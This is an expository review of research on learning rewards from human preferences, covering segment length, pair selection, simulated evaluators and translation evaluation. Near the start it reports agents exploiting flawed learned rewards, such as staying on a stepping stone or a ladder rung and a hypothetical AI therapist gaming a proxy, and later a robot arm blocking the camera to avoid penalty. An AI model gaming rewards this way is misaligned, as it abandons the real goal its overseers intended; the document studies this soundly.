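*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task in which an agent learns the worst possible behaviour when a program stores people's forecasts as rewards. Storing them this way may seem harmless, because the agent would get credit for making progress and might learn to do the task as a person would.

Their task has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where it earns nothing, until it gets a chance to move to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can move to the goal, where it earns a large reward and is sent back to the common state. Suppose the reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An average round then takes 102 steps and earns 99, about 0.97 per step.

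Suppose that the learned reward is right except at the stepping stone, where the program has recorded 5 instead of −1 because people like to see the agent get there. An agent that keeps going to the goal earns a learned reward of 105 per round, or 1.03 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this task.

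Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens however slightly a program mixes forecasts into the reward, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how short clips can cause the mixing. If evaluators judge by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, the steps differ only in where they lead, so the evaluators' answers depend on the prospects there. With unlimited answers, a program that fits partial return learns only those prospects as its reward. Longer clips contain more of the real reward, so the program learns a mixture, which can still trap the agent.

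There is some evidence of this outside the theory. Marklund and Van Roy note that the rewards learned in Christiano and colleagues' experiments rose in anticipation of events, despite the instructions. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 2018 study that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. It had to pass a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive behaviour that learns that a patient holding out for a minute is a good sign. It keeps getting patients to hold out for a minute but doesn't cure them.

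The damage depends on the task, though, and is greatest when an agent can rarely revisit the goal but can stay at a stepping stone indefinitely. In the delivery game, partial return still led to nearly perfect driving once the researchers added the right pairs, even though people looked ahead.

### Getting people to follow the formula

If people don't judge clips the way the formula describes, researchers can try to get them to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments that tried this with the delivery game. In one, 39 people saw each clip's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. In another, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the quantities. They also tried changing only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate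 outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Different question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

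Showing people the quantity had a clear effect, but researchers can do this only if they know the true rewards, in which case they wouldn't need people's preferences. Training is more practical, but the skill of calculating regret didn't carry over to a new game about a spaceship, and people who had learned it reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned partial return. The untrained group in the spaceship game already followed regret fairly closely. Their answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

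The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider the expected outcome, including good and bad luck. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not towards the intended rule.

These results come from small groups. The statistical tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, but each person in the training and question experiments made 50, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The researchers also replaced 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

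Better agreement with a formula also doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to use partial return did so, but the program learned comparatively poor rewards from their answers. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

### Comparing whole runs

Another option is not to cut the runs at all. Suppose that two runs start from the same position and both continue to the end. Nothing is left to collect, so $V^*(s_T)$ is zero for both, and the value of the start cancels out. The difference in regret is then just the difference in total reward:

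$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = R(A) - R(B) .$$

In a game without luck, it therefore no longer matters which of these rules people follow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses whole runs partly to avoid fitting the wrong rule to people's answers.

Whole runs can take a long time to watch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used tasks ranging from watering tomatoes in a small grid, which takes 100 steps, to giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, which takes 5,760. Even at ten steps per second, a person would need over 19 minutes to watch one pair of insulin runs. Their method reduces the number of comparisons needed by starting from a reward function that a person has written and learning only the corrections. Getting enough answers from human experts would still have been too expensive,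 so the researchers used simulated ones. But simulated evaluators don't get tired or forget the beginning of a run, so the results don't show whether people could judge such long runs accurately. The researchers also say it is unclear whether people would judge whole runs by regret, which matters when luck affects the outcome.

Short clips can avoid part of the problem if both clips in a pair have the same start position and the same end position. The values at both ends then cancel, and partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all give the same odds, even if the evaluator has the wrong map. Such pairs are easy to make on a grid, where many routes join the same two squares, but two videos of a real robot will almost never match so exactly. These pairs also can't show which endings people prefer.

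## How long a segment should be when viewing time is fixed

An evaluator can judge more short clips than whole runs in the same viewing time, but her answers about clips depend more on guesses about what happens after each one ends. *SP3O* gives a formula for this trade-off. It describes a training method that adjusts the agent's behaviour directly from comparisons of segments, without a reward model.

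The method assumes that people judge a segment by a form of bootstrapped return in which later rewards count for less. An evaluator's score for a segment is the reward she sees before the last step, plus her forecast of everything the agent will earn from that step onwards if it keeps behaving as it does now. The average of these scores tells the program how good the current behaviour is. Proposition 1 in the paper states that, with probability $1-\delta$, the error in this average is at most

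$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu .$$

- $L$ is the number of steps in each segment.
- $N$ is the total number of steps in all the segments shown.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward one step earlier.
- $\delta$ is the chance that the error exceeds the limit.
- $\nu$ is the most by which a forecast can be wrong.

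The first term is the error from seeing too few segments. Each comparison uses two segments of length $L$, so $N$ steps make $N/(2L)$ pairs, and doubling the length halves the number of pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers within a fixed range, this raises the first term by about 41%. Short segments don't need fewer samples, because every score includes a forecast of the whole future. Since rewards here lie between 0 and 1 per step, a score can fall anywhere between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ at any segment length.

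The second term is the error from bad forecasts. Longer segments reduce it because the forecast starts later, so its errors are discounted more. Showing more segments doesn't reduce it, because the proposition allows all the forecasts to be wrong in the same direction.

### Forty-three steps or seventy-one

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.95, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\nu$ is 5. The highest possible score is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so a forecast can be wrong by up to a quarter of the scale. With 10,000 steps of viewing and segments of 43 steps, the limit is

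$$20\sqrt{\frac{43 \times 3.689}{10{,}000}} + 0.95^{42} \times 5 \approx 2.52 + 0.58 = 3.10 .$$

The table gives the limit at other lengths, with each figure rounded separately.

| Segment length | Forecast term | Sampling term, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Sampling term, N = 100,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.38 | 5.38 | 0.12 | 5.12 |
| 25 | 1.46 | 1.92 | 3.38 | 0.61 | 2.07 |
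| 43 | 0.58 | 2.52 | **3.10** | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| 71 | 0.14 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 1.02 | **1.16** |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.84 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 1.25 |

The best length is 43 steps for the smaller budget and 71 for the larger one. With more viewing time, there are enough pairs to keep the sampling term small even when segments are longer, and longer segments rely less on forecasts. The exact length matters little, since with 10,000 steps any length from 30 to 60 keeps the limit within 5% of its lowest value.

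The best length is much more sensitive to $\nu$. If forecasts are wrong by at most 1 instead of 5, the best length for 10,000 steps falls from 43 to a single step. This makes sense in the formula, because an evaluator who can forecast well from any position needs to see only the position. But a real evaluator's forecasts would get worse as segments got shorter, and Proposition 1 doesn't account for this because it treats $\nu$ as a constant. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so the length with the lowest limit may not have the lowest error.

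### A running robot and 4,000 seeds

*SP3O* tests the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with runs of 1,000 steps. The researchers tried segments of 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, at six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. For each budget, they averaged the final performance over 4,000 repetitions of the training with different random seeds. The best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

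The test supports the direction of the prediction more strongly than its exact values. The discount factor was 0.99, which makes the distant future matter more. If forecasts could again be wrong by a quarter of the scale, the formula would give a best length of about 250 steps for the researchers' standard budget, far outside the range they tried. Their main experiment used only 100 seeds, while this test needed 4,000, which also suggests that the differences between lengths were small.

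The simulated evaluator also used the rewards that the agent actually earned after the cut rather than a forecast of them, as if a person had watched more of the video. Those rewards depend partly on luck, but luck mostly averages out over many pairs, unlike the one-sided errors that the proposition allows. The best length may therefore have risen for a reason other than the one in the formula.

The budget is also unlike any that a team could set for people. The standard budget of 90,000 steps per update equals 45 pairs of whole runs. The program drew these steps from only ten runs, or 10,000 different steps, so it used each one nine times on average. The proposition, however, assumes that segments are independent. The program also needed 50 simulated answers for every pair, because it estimated how much better one segment was from the share of answers favouring it. For example, if 35 of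 50 answers favour $A$, the program inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to get a gap of 0.85. A single answer would give a share of 0 or 1, and therefore an infinite gap.

With 20-step segments, the standard budget allows 2,250 pairs and 112,500 answers per update, or more than 11 million answers over the 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robot task. The budget counts each pair once regardless of how many evaluators watch it, so the total viewing time for 50 people would be 50 times the time given by $N$.

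In a broader comparison on three simulated robots, the researchers used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps for their own method and whole runs for the other methods. When the runs were longest, at least one of the three segment lengths beat all the other methods. Two of those methods, Online DPO and P3O, had the same total number of steps to compare as the researchers' method. The results are better evidence for cutting up long runs than for any particular length, since taking the best of three lengths favors the researchers' method over methods tested with only one.

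### Sentences instead of whole continuations

In its second experiment, *SP3O* trained GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to continue provocative prompts without producing toxic language. For each prompt, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations, while the new method split them at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks and compared randomly paired sentences. An evaluator would have had a similar amount to read in either case. Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1, judged the comparisons, and a text was preferred if it scored at least 0.05 lower than the other.

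Comparing sentences worked better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. When the model could write 128 or 256 tokens, comparing sentences reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods slowed down. A longer continuation provides more pairs of sentences to compare, but still only one comparison of the full text.

Toxicity is a favourable case for splitting text into single sentences, because an insult usually fits inside one. But a sentence can be harmless alone and offensive as a reply to the one before, and a judge shown single sentences will miss that. Contradictions between paragraphs would be even harder to catch. The experiment also compared only two ways of dividing the text, so it doesn't show whether an intermediate length, such as two or three sentences, would have been better.

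### Thumbs up and totals

Proposition 1 assumes that the program can read an evaluator's scores as numbers, but people usually give only a choice. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) show how much this difference matters in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divide each run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and collect one judgment per segment. Evaluators watch the whole run whatever $m$ is, so shorter segments give more judgments for the same amount of viewing. The researchers measure how much less reward the agent earns while learning than it would have earned by behaving perfectly from the start.

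With *binary feedback*, the evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A segment with total reward $R$ gets a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-R})$. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 per step and another earns 0.4. Over 100 steps their totals are 50 and 40, and both are practically certain to get a thumbs up, so the answers can't show which is better. Over five steps the totals are 2.5 and 2, and the probabilities are 92% and 88%. Over two steps the probabilities are 73% and 69%. Shorter segments bring the totals into a range where the answers vary, and the program can learn from that variation.

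Du and colleagues prove that the loss for their algorithm is at most a quantity that contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a nearly identical factor in the hardest cases. In their experiments, runs lasted 100 steps, $r_{\max}$ was 0.5, and $m$ ranged from 1 to 100. The factor is about 3.5 for 20 segments and 72 billion for one. The measured loss couldn't grow by anything like that much, since even the worst agent can lose only so much reward, but it did climb steeply as the segments got longer.

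With *sum feedback*, the evaluator reports a segment's total reward with some noise. Finer segments barely helped, because ten reports on tenths of a run give the same information about the run's total reward as one report on the whole, and performance depends on that total. Du and colleagues prove that the best achievable loss doesn't depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the loss stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

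This does not contradict Proposition 1, in which longer segments increase the sampling error even though the scores are numbers, because the scores cover different things. In *SP3O* each score includes a forecast of the entire future, so ten short segments provide ten estimates of how good the behaviour is, whereas in Du and colleagues' model each score covers only the rewards inside the segment.

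The result for sum feedback also depends on how people's errors grow with segment length. It relies on the assumption that each step adds independent noise, so a segment four times as long has twice the typical error. If people instead made errors of the same size in every report, regardless of segment length, long segments would be better because a run would need fewer reports. If errors grew faster than assumed because people lost track, short segments would be better. We can't determine from the model which of these is true.

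The steep disadvantage of long segments under binary feedback applies to judging one segment at a time. A comparison depends only on the gap between the two segments' totals, so an evaluator can still tell apart two segments that would both get a thumbs up. Comparisons lose information when the gap is large, because a gap of 10 and a gap of 20 both produce near-certain answers. Short segments should therefore help less with comparisons of similar behaviour than Du and colleagues' factor suggests.

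### Equal and unequal cuts

Du and colleagues motivate their model with a car journey divided into parts such as crossing an intersection, reversing and parking, which are easier to judge than the whole journey. These parts would differ in length, but Du and colleagues' theory covers only segments of equal length. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to unequal segments and to tasks with too many situations to list one by one, and finds the same contrast between binary and sum feedback.

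For unequal segments with binary feedback, their limit on the loss grows with the square root of a sum in which a segment of length $\ell$ contributes

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}} .$$

If a run has 24 steps and $r_{\max}$ is 0.5, four segments of six steps contribute 89 in total. Three segments of two steps and one of 18 contribute about 8,120, almost all of it from the long segment. This part of the limit is then nearly ten times as large as with equal segments. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with four and six segments, equal lengths also gave the smallest loss, and the loss generally rose as the lengths became more uneven.

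They leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from segments of unequal length. Their simulated evaluator is also as accurate on half a parking manoeuvre as on a complete one. If people judge complete manoeuvres more accurately, that improvement could outweigh the statistical disadvantage of a few longer segments.

### Longer segments with the same number of answers

Longer segments seem to do better in the simulated tests by Knox and colleagues, but those tests fixed the number of preferences rather than the viewing time. They used 30 randomly generated delivery maps, segments of 1 to 20 moves, and between 3 and 3,000 preferences. A preference between 20-move segments counted the same as one between single moves, although it covered 20 times as much driving.

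They ranked the segment lengths by how often the program learned nearly perfect driving, then measured how closely that ranking followed length. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that longer segments were always better.

| Rule the simulated evaluator followed | Random variation in answers | Average correlation with length | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 (p = 0.016) | Large |
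| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 (p = 0.016) | Smaller but visible |
| Regret | No | 0.25 (p = 0.219) | None visible |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 (p = 0.016) | Minor |

Length helped most under partial return, probably because longer segments include more of the consequences that this rule otherwise leaves out. Under regret, the evaluator already takes the future into account perfectly, so there is less to gain from length. The tests are consistent with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 finding that a longer clip is more useful per comparison, but they can't show which length is best per minute of viewing. Knox and colleagues also point out that long segments make it harder to work out which moves deserve the credit.

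*PAWS* measures how segment length affects performance when the total amount of behaviour is roughly equal. It used 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments, 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments, and so on, in ten simulated robot-arm tasks to train a model to score segments. When the model was applied to single steps, as in most methods, performance fell sharply as segments grew from 1 step to about 16 and stayed low after that. Performance was much more stable when the model was applied to whole segments.

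Some of the harm from long segments therefore comes from how the program uses the answers, and changing the program can reduce that harm without changing what people watch. Single steps did well in this test only because the simulated evaluator could judge them. The researchers consider one step too little for a reliable preference.

### When simulated answers match people's

Every length test in this section used simulated evaluators. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) checked how well such evaluators predict the results of training with human ones. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged every pair of clips and the majority decided. The simulated evaluator always chose the clip with the higher total reward.

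Robots trained on people's answers and robots trained on simulated answers performed nearly equally well until the last round of feedback. After that, the robots trained on simulated answers did better. The scores below are fractions of the score a robot achieved when trained on the benchmark's own reward.

| Task | People, up to the last round | Simulated, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
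|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Robots trained on the crowd's answers performed about as well as robots trained on the simulated answers, even though the answers often differed. In the first round, the crowd's majority matched the simulated answer on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The robots trained on the crowd's answers from that round did slightly better than those trained on the simulated answers. One difference was that people often called a pair equal, while the simulated evaluator never did.

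Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have more trouble guiding a robot once its behaviour is close to the target. But people agreed with each other more in the later rounds, with a chance-corrected agreement coefficient rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. Selecting the first-round pairs with the highest agreement didn't reliably help, and for walking it gave a score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for a random selection. Because the benchmark's reward was used both to produce the simulated answers and to score the robots, some of the gap in the later rounds may reflect a difference between what people wanted and what the benchmark rewards.

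These results suggest that simulated answers can reasonably stand in for human ones when comparing training methods early in training, when behaviour is varied and mostly bad. They give less support to using simulated answers to find the best segment length at the end of training, as in the HalfCheetah test. Metcalf and colleagues also didn't vary clip length, so their results can't show whether people and simulated evaluators differ more as clips get longer.

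Neither the formula nor the simulated evaluators allow for fatigue, so the only disadvantage of long segments in Proposition 1 is statistical, in that there are fewer of them. Evaluator overload would add to that disadvantage. In the example with 10,000 steps, if overload added an error of 0.02 for every step in a segment, the best length would fall from 43 steps to 31. Time spent getting one's bearings favors longer segments, because each extra pair then takes more time. If it took as long as watching 40 steps for each pair, and there were no overload, the best length would rise from 43 steps to 48. The 0.02 and the 40 steps are invented, and only timed tests with people could replace them with real figures.

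## Pairs of clips chosen by the learning algorithm

People see very little of what an agent does, whatever the length of the clips. In the 2017 experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of it. Knox and colleagues chose many of the pairs for the delivery game themselves, but in most training systems a program chooses the pairs. The program isn't designed to make the agent look good, but its choices still affect how often evaluators make mistakes.

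### Selection by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask people about the pairs that would teach the reward model most. They trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random sample of the answers collected so far. The program then chose pairs as follows:

1. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, for example 200 pairs to find 20.
2. For every pair, each model predicted the probability that an evaluator would prefer the first clip.
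3. The program calculated the variance of the three predictions, which measures how far apart they are.
4. It showed people the pairs with the highest variance.

| Pair (invented) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.107 |
| B | 48% | 50% | 52% | 0.0003 |
| C | 95% | 97% | 99% | 0.0003 |

People would see pair A. The program skips pair C because all three models predict the same answer, and pair B because all three predict that either answer is equally likely.

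To test the rule, the researchers trained the agents again with pairs picked at random. In some tasks, the disagreement rule did worse than random selection. The researchers call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites studies from 2018 and 2021 in which carefully selected pairs often did only slightly better than random ones.

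The 2017 test used only synthetic labels, all of them correct, so human error can't explain why the rule sometimes did harm. With real evaluators, the rule could also make the answers less accurate.

### Why the chosen pairs can be hard to judge

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an evaluator picks the better clip 98% of the time if the clips' totals differ by 4, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

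In the S-EPOA paper, Mu and colleagues argue that selecting pairs by disagreement favors close ones. Suppose the three models' estimates of the gap between two clips are off by −1, 0 and +1. If the true gap is zero, they predict 27%, 50% and 73%. If the true gap is 4, they predict 95%, 98% and 99%. The errors in the estimated gap are the same in both cases, but the variance of the predictions is about 120 times higher for the close pair because the formula's curve is steepest at zero.

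The argument assumes that the models are equally uncertain about every clip, but they may be much less certain about unfamiliar behaviour. If their errors on a gap of 4 are −4, 0 and +4, they predict 50%, 98% and almost 100%. The variance of these predictions is higher than for the close pair, so the program selects a pair that a person would find easy. Whether the program selects hard pairs therefore depends on why the models disagree.

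In one set of simulated tests, choosing pairs by disagreement tended to select clips with similar returns. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated evaluator that skipped a pair if the returns differed by less than half of a typical clip's return. On four tasks, the evaluator could answer only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% of those chosen by a basic method that did not use disagreement.

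The robots trained on pairs chosen by disagreement still did better on all nine tasks in the main comparison, although another table in the paper gives the basic method much higher scores on two of them. The simulated evaluator never answered wrongly, so at worst a close pair produced no answer. A person may guess instead. The formula allows for wrong guesses, and with enough answers about similar pairs a program could learn that the gap between the clips is small. But with only a few hundred answers, each usually about a different pair, it can easily learn the mistakes as if they were correct.

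### How often people get close pairs wrong

S-EPOA reports that its researchers made more mistakes on pairs with similar returns. They judged 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each level of difference in return. For the simulated robot Cheetah, the instruction was to choose the faster run, or the one that covered more distance if the speeds were similar. With only 60 answers at each level, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The researchers also knew the tasks well, so newcomers might make more mistakes.

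*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer figures. Five people each judged 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. A third video showed the target posture, and their task was to choose the robot whose body height and tilt were closer to the target, or answer "Can't decide". The researchers measured how much closer one robot was than the other, on a scale where 0.1 could mean that one robot's body was about 6 cm further from the target height.

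At the smallest differences, people were undecided on around 60% of pairs. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. At differences above 0.3, all their choices were right, and above 0.4 nobody was undecided. The target video gave every pair a correct answer, so these figures don't reflect the added difficulty of having to decide for oneself what good walking looks like.

### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

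S-EPOA tries to find pairs that are both informative and easy to judge. Before anyone answers a question, the robot practises until it has a range of distinct behaviours, called skills. A separate model then estimates the total reward that each skill earns, according to the current reward model. The program gives each pair of clips the score

$$(1 + D)(1 + V),$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two skills' estimated rewards and $V$ is the variance of the reward models' predictions. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the greatest possible disagreement but equally good skills scores 2, while a pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the program prefers the second pair.

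The researchers tested this with a simulated evaluator that guessed whenever the two full runs had similar returns. The table gives the share of pairs on which it didn't guess.

| Task | Disagreement alone | S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged robot, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The improvement was large on two tasks and small on the others, and most pairs were still too close. The researchers themselves also judged 20 pairs from each of three training runs per method. Their answers matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's pairs than for pairs chosen by three other methods.

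Robots trained with S-EPOA learned better than the others even when the simulated evaluator made no mistakes, so fewer wrong answers can explain only part of the benefit. The early practice also improved the results considerably, including when the program later chose pairs by disagreement alone.

CLARIFY selects pairs from a fixed collection of recordings and learns from the pairs that people skip. A neural network maps the clips so that two clips are far apart if an evaluator could rank them and close together if she couldn't. The program favors pairs at distances where people have usually given clear answers, then uses disagreement to choose among the remaining pairs.

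The researchers tried this on a walking robot, using human answers. They trained it three times with each method and judged 100 pairs of 1.5-second clips each time.

| | CLARIFY | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 87% | 67% |
| Robot's final score | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 pairs, CLARIFY therefore produced about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while disagreement alone produced about 36 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy differed by 20 percentage points even though the task and clip length were the same and the evaluators were again the researchers, so accuracy depends on how the pairs were chosen as well as on who judged them.

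Mu and colleagues ran each method only three times, and they don't mention hiding from the evaluators which method had chosen a pair. People who expect one method's pairs to be clearer may skip fewer of them. The robot also scored far below the 796 it reached with CLARIFY and 200 simulated answers, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from human error and how much from having half as many answers.

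*STAIR* (2025) describes a test that did hide which program had chosen each pair of clips. The researchers watched shuffled pairs of two-second clips and judged whether both clips showed the same stage of a task. Matching the stages matters because clips from different stages can be hard to rank even when they look completely different. For example, it isn't obvious whether an arm reaching smoothly for a drawer is doing better than one clumsily pulling a drawer open.

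This may be a weakness of the method that Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) present in *SENIOR*. The method looks for clips in which a robot arm moves a lot, then pairs clips in which it moves in different directions. They expect such pairs to be easy for people to judge, but they trained the robots with simulated answers based on the true reward. Their results do show that accuracy matters, because the method did much worse on both tasks they tried when they made 10% of the simulated answers wrong.

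Kadokawa and colleagues tested DAPPER, a method for selecting pairs, with an AI model, GPT-5, as the evaluator. DAPPER trains a new version of the robot's behaviour from scratch after each round of answers and compares it with earlier versions. A second model learns from past "Can't decide" answers which pairs people can judge. GPT-5 saw three frames from each video. It failed to decide on 47% of the pairs from a standard method and judged 62% of the rest correctly. With DAPPER, it failed to decide on 24% and judged 85% of the rest correctly. The robot trained with DAPPER reached the target posture, while the one trained with the standard method learned almost nothing. DAPPER also rewards each new version for behaving differently from earlier ones, so the improvement came from both the change in behaviour and the choice of pairs.

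### Clips of what the agent does now

A pair can be easy to judge and still be of little use to the agent. Many programs draw clips from everything the agent has done in training, including behaviour it has since abandoned. Hu and colleagues found that selecting clips at random or by disagreement often produced clips of this abandoned behaviour. An answer about them may improve the reward model overall, but mostly in situations the agent no longer gets into.

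Their remedy is to choose pairs at random from the agent's latest runs, in most tasks only the last ten. With 100 simulated answers, a walking robot trained with the full method scored 803, compared with 389 for a standard method that used disagreement to choose pairs and 949 for training on the true reward. The full method also has the agent practise more on recent experience and reuses each answer for shorter pieces of the same clips, but restricting the choice of clips helped on its own. Performance fell when the researchers took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the agent's whole history instead.

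Old clips probably don't explain why choosing pairs by disagreement did badly in 2017. Christiano and colleagues' agents learned only from fresh behaviour, and Hu and colleagues say that old clips aren't a problem for such systems.

Using recent clips may also make the evaluator's job harder. Kadokawa and colleagues compare clips from different versions of an agent because, they note, clips from a single version tend to look alike. Recent clips could therefore be more useful to the agent but lead people to make more mistakes. Hu and colleagues' main tests would show only the benefit, because they used a simulated evaluator that could rank any two clips, however similar.

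### What easy pairs leave out

Showing people only the easiest pairs also works badly. When one test in CLARIFY used only pairs at the distances where clear answers were most common, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% for turning a dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping an object into place. CLARIFY suggests that the selected pairs were too similar to one another. In Kadokawa and colleagues' tests with a simulated evaluator, a strong preference for easy pairs produced more answerable questions but made learning less efficient.

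Even a varied set of easy pairs can leave out the comparisons that matter late in training. Suppose that a good walk is worth 5, a decent walk 4.5 and a fall 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the good walk to the fall 99.3% of the time and the decent walk to the fall 98.9% of the time. Distinguishing these percentages reliably would take more than 3,000 answers about each pair. If people compare the two walks directly, they prefer the good one 62% of the time, and about 60 answers are enough to show that this isn't chance. Many of those 60 answers will be wrong, but they are still more useful for ranking the two walks than thousands of nearly perfect answers about falls.

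A program that avoids all close pairs may therefore produce a robot that doesn't fall but never learns to walk well. It makes more sense to show some close pairs and ask several people about each. None of these studies tested how best to divide the answers between close and easy pairs.

### Ties and skipped pairs

Evaluators in the 2017 experiments could answer "tie" if the clips looked about the same or "can't tell" if they didn't understand them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, so the reward model's penalty was lowest when it gave both the same total reward. Christiano and colleagues say ties are quite informative as long as they aren't too common. The program discarded pairs marked "can't tell", and the instructions asked people to use that answer only if they were truly confused.

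Later methods often treat "equally good" and "incomparable" as the same answer. In SENIOR's notation, both get a half-and-half label, which would teach the reward model that two confusing clips are equally good. CLARIFY and DAPPER leave undecided pairs out when they fit the reward model. CLARIFY uses them only to choose later pairs, while DAPPER also uses them to set how much to reward each new version of the robot's behaviour for being easy to tell apart from earlier ones. Leaving these pairs out of the reward model avoids false ties, but it also discards useful information from real ones, such as when an evaluator says that two equally good routes to a cup are tied.

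Letting people skip pairs can greatly reduce wrong answers. Suppose people judge 100 of the closest pairs in Kadokawa and colleagues' experiment, are undecided on 60, and are right on about 80% of the other 40. They give 8 wrong answers. Having to guess on the 60 they skipped would add about 30 more and raise the share of wrong answers from 20% to 38%.

However, evaluators mostly skip close pairs, so the remaining answers make the agent's behaviours look easier to tell apart than they are. An evaluator can also raise her measured accuracy by skipping more often. This didn't happen in the CLARIFY trial, where people skipped fewer pairs and were also more accurate, but readers can't rule it out when a study reports accuracy without the share of skipped pairs.

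Skipping can also hide bad behaviour. If a robot's arm blocks the camera and evaluators answer "can't tell" every time, the program discards those pairs, and the reward model is never trained to penalise blocking the view. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in a task where the agent had to keep a pendulum upright. They expected many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum was often off the side of the screen, so they told evaluators to prefer a clip showing a pendulum that hadn't fallen over a clip showing no pendulum.

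## Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Researchers who compare translation systems have mostly asked people to judge single sentences, because judging a whole article costs several times as much. Robotics researchers use short clips for much the same reason. Most translation systems also used to translate each sentence separately, so their sentences fitted together well only by luck.

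In 2018, Microsoft researchers led by Hany Hassan announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Following the usual evaluation practice of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, they had bilingual crowd workers score translations of single sentences, shown in random order, from 0 to 100. The system's average score didn't differ significantly from that of professional translators, which was how the researchers defined parity. But a test that isn't sensitive enough can miss a real difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether showing sentences in isolation had hidden one.

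Professional translators compared the machine and human translations from Microsoft's published data and chose the better one, with ties allowed. Each translator judged both single sentences and complete news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese source and judged *adequacy*, or how well the English expresses its meaning. The others saw only the English and judged *fluency*, or how good the English is.

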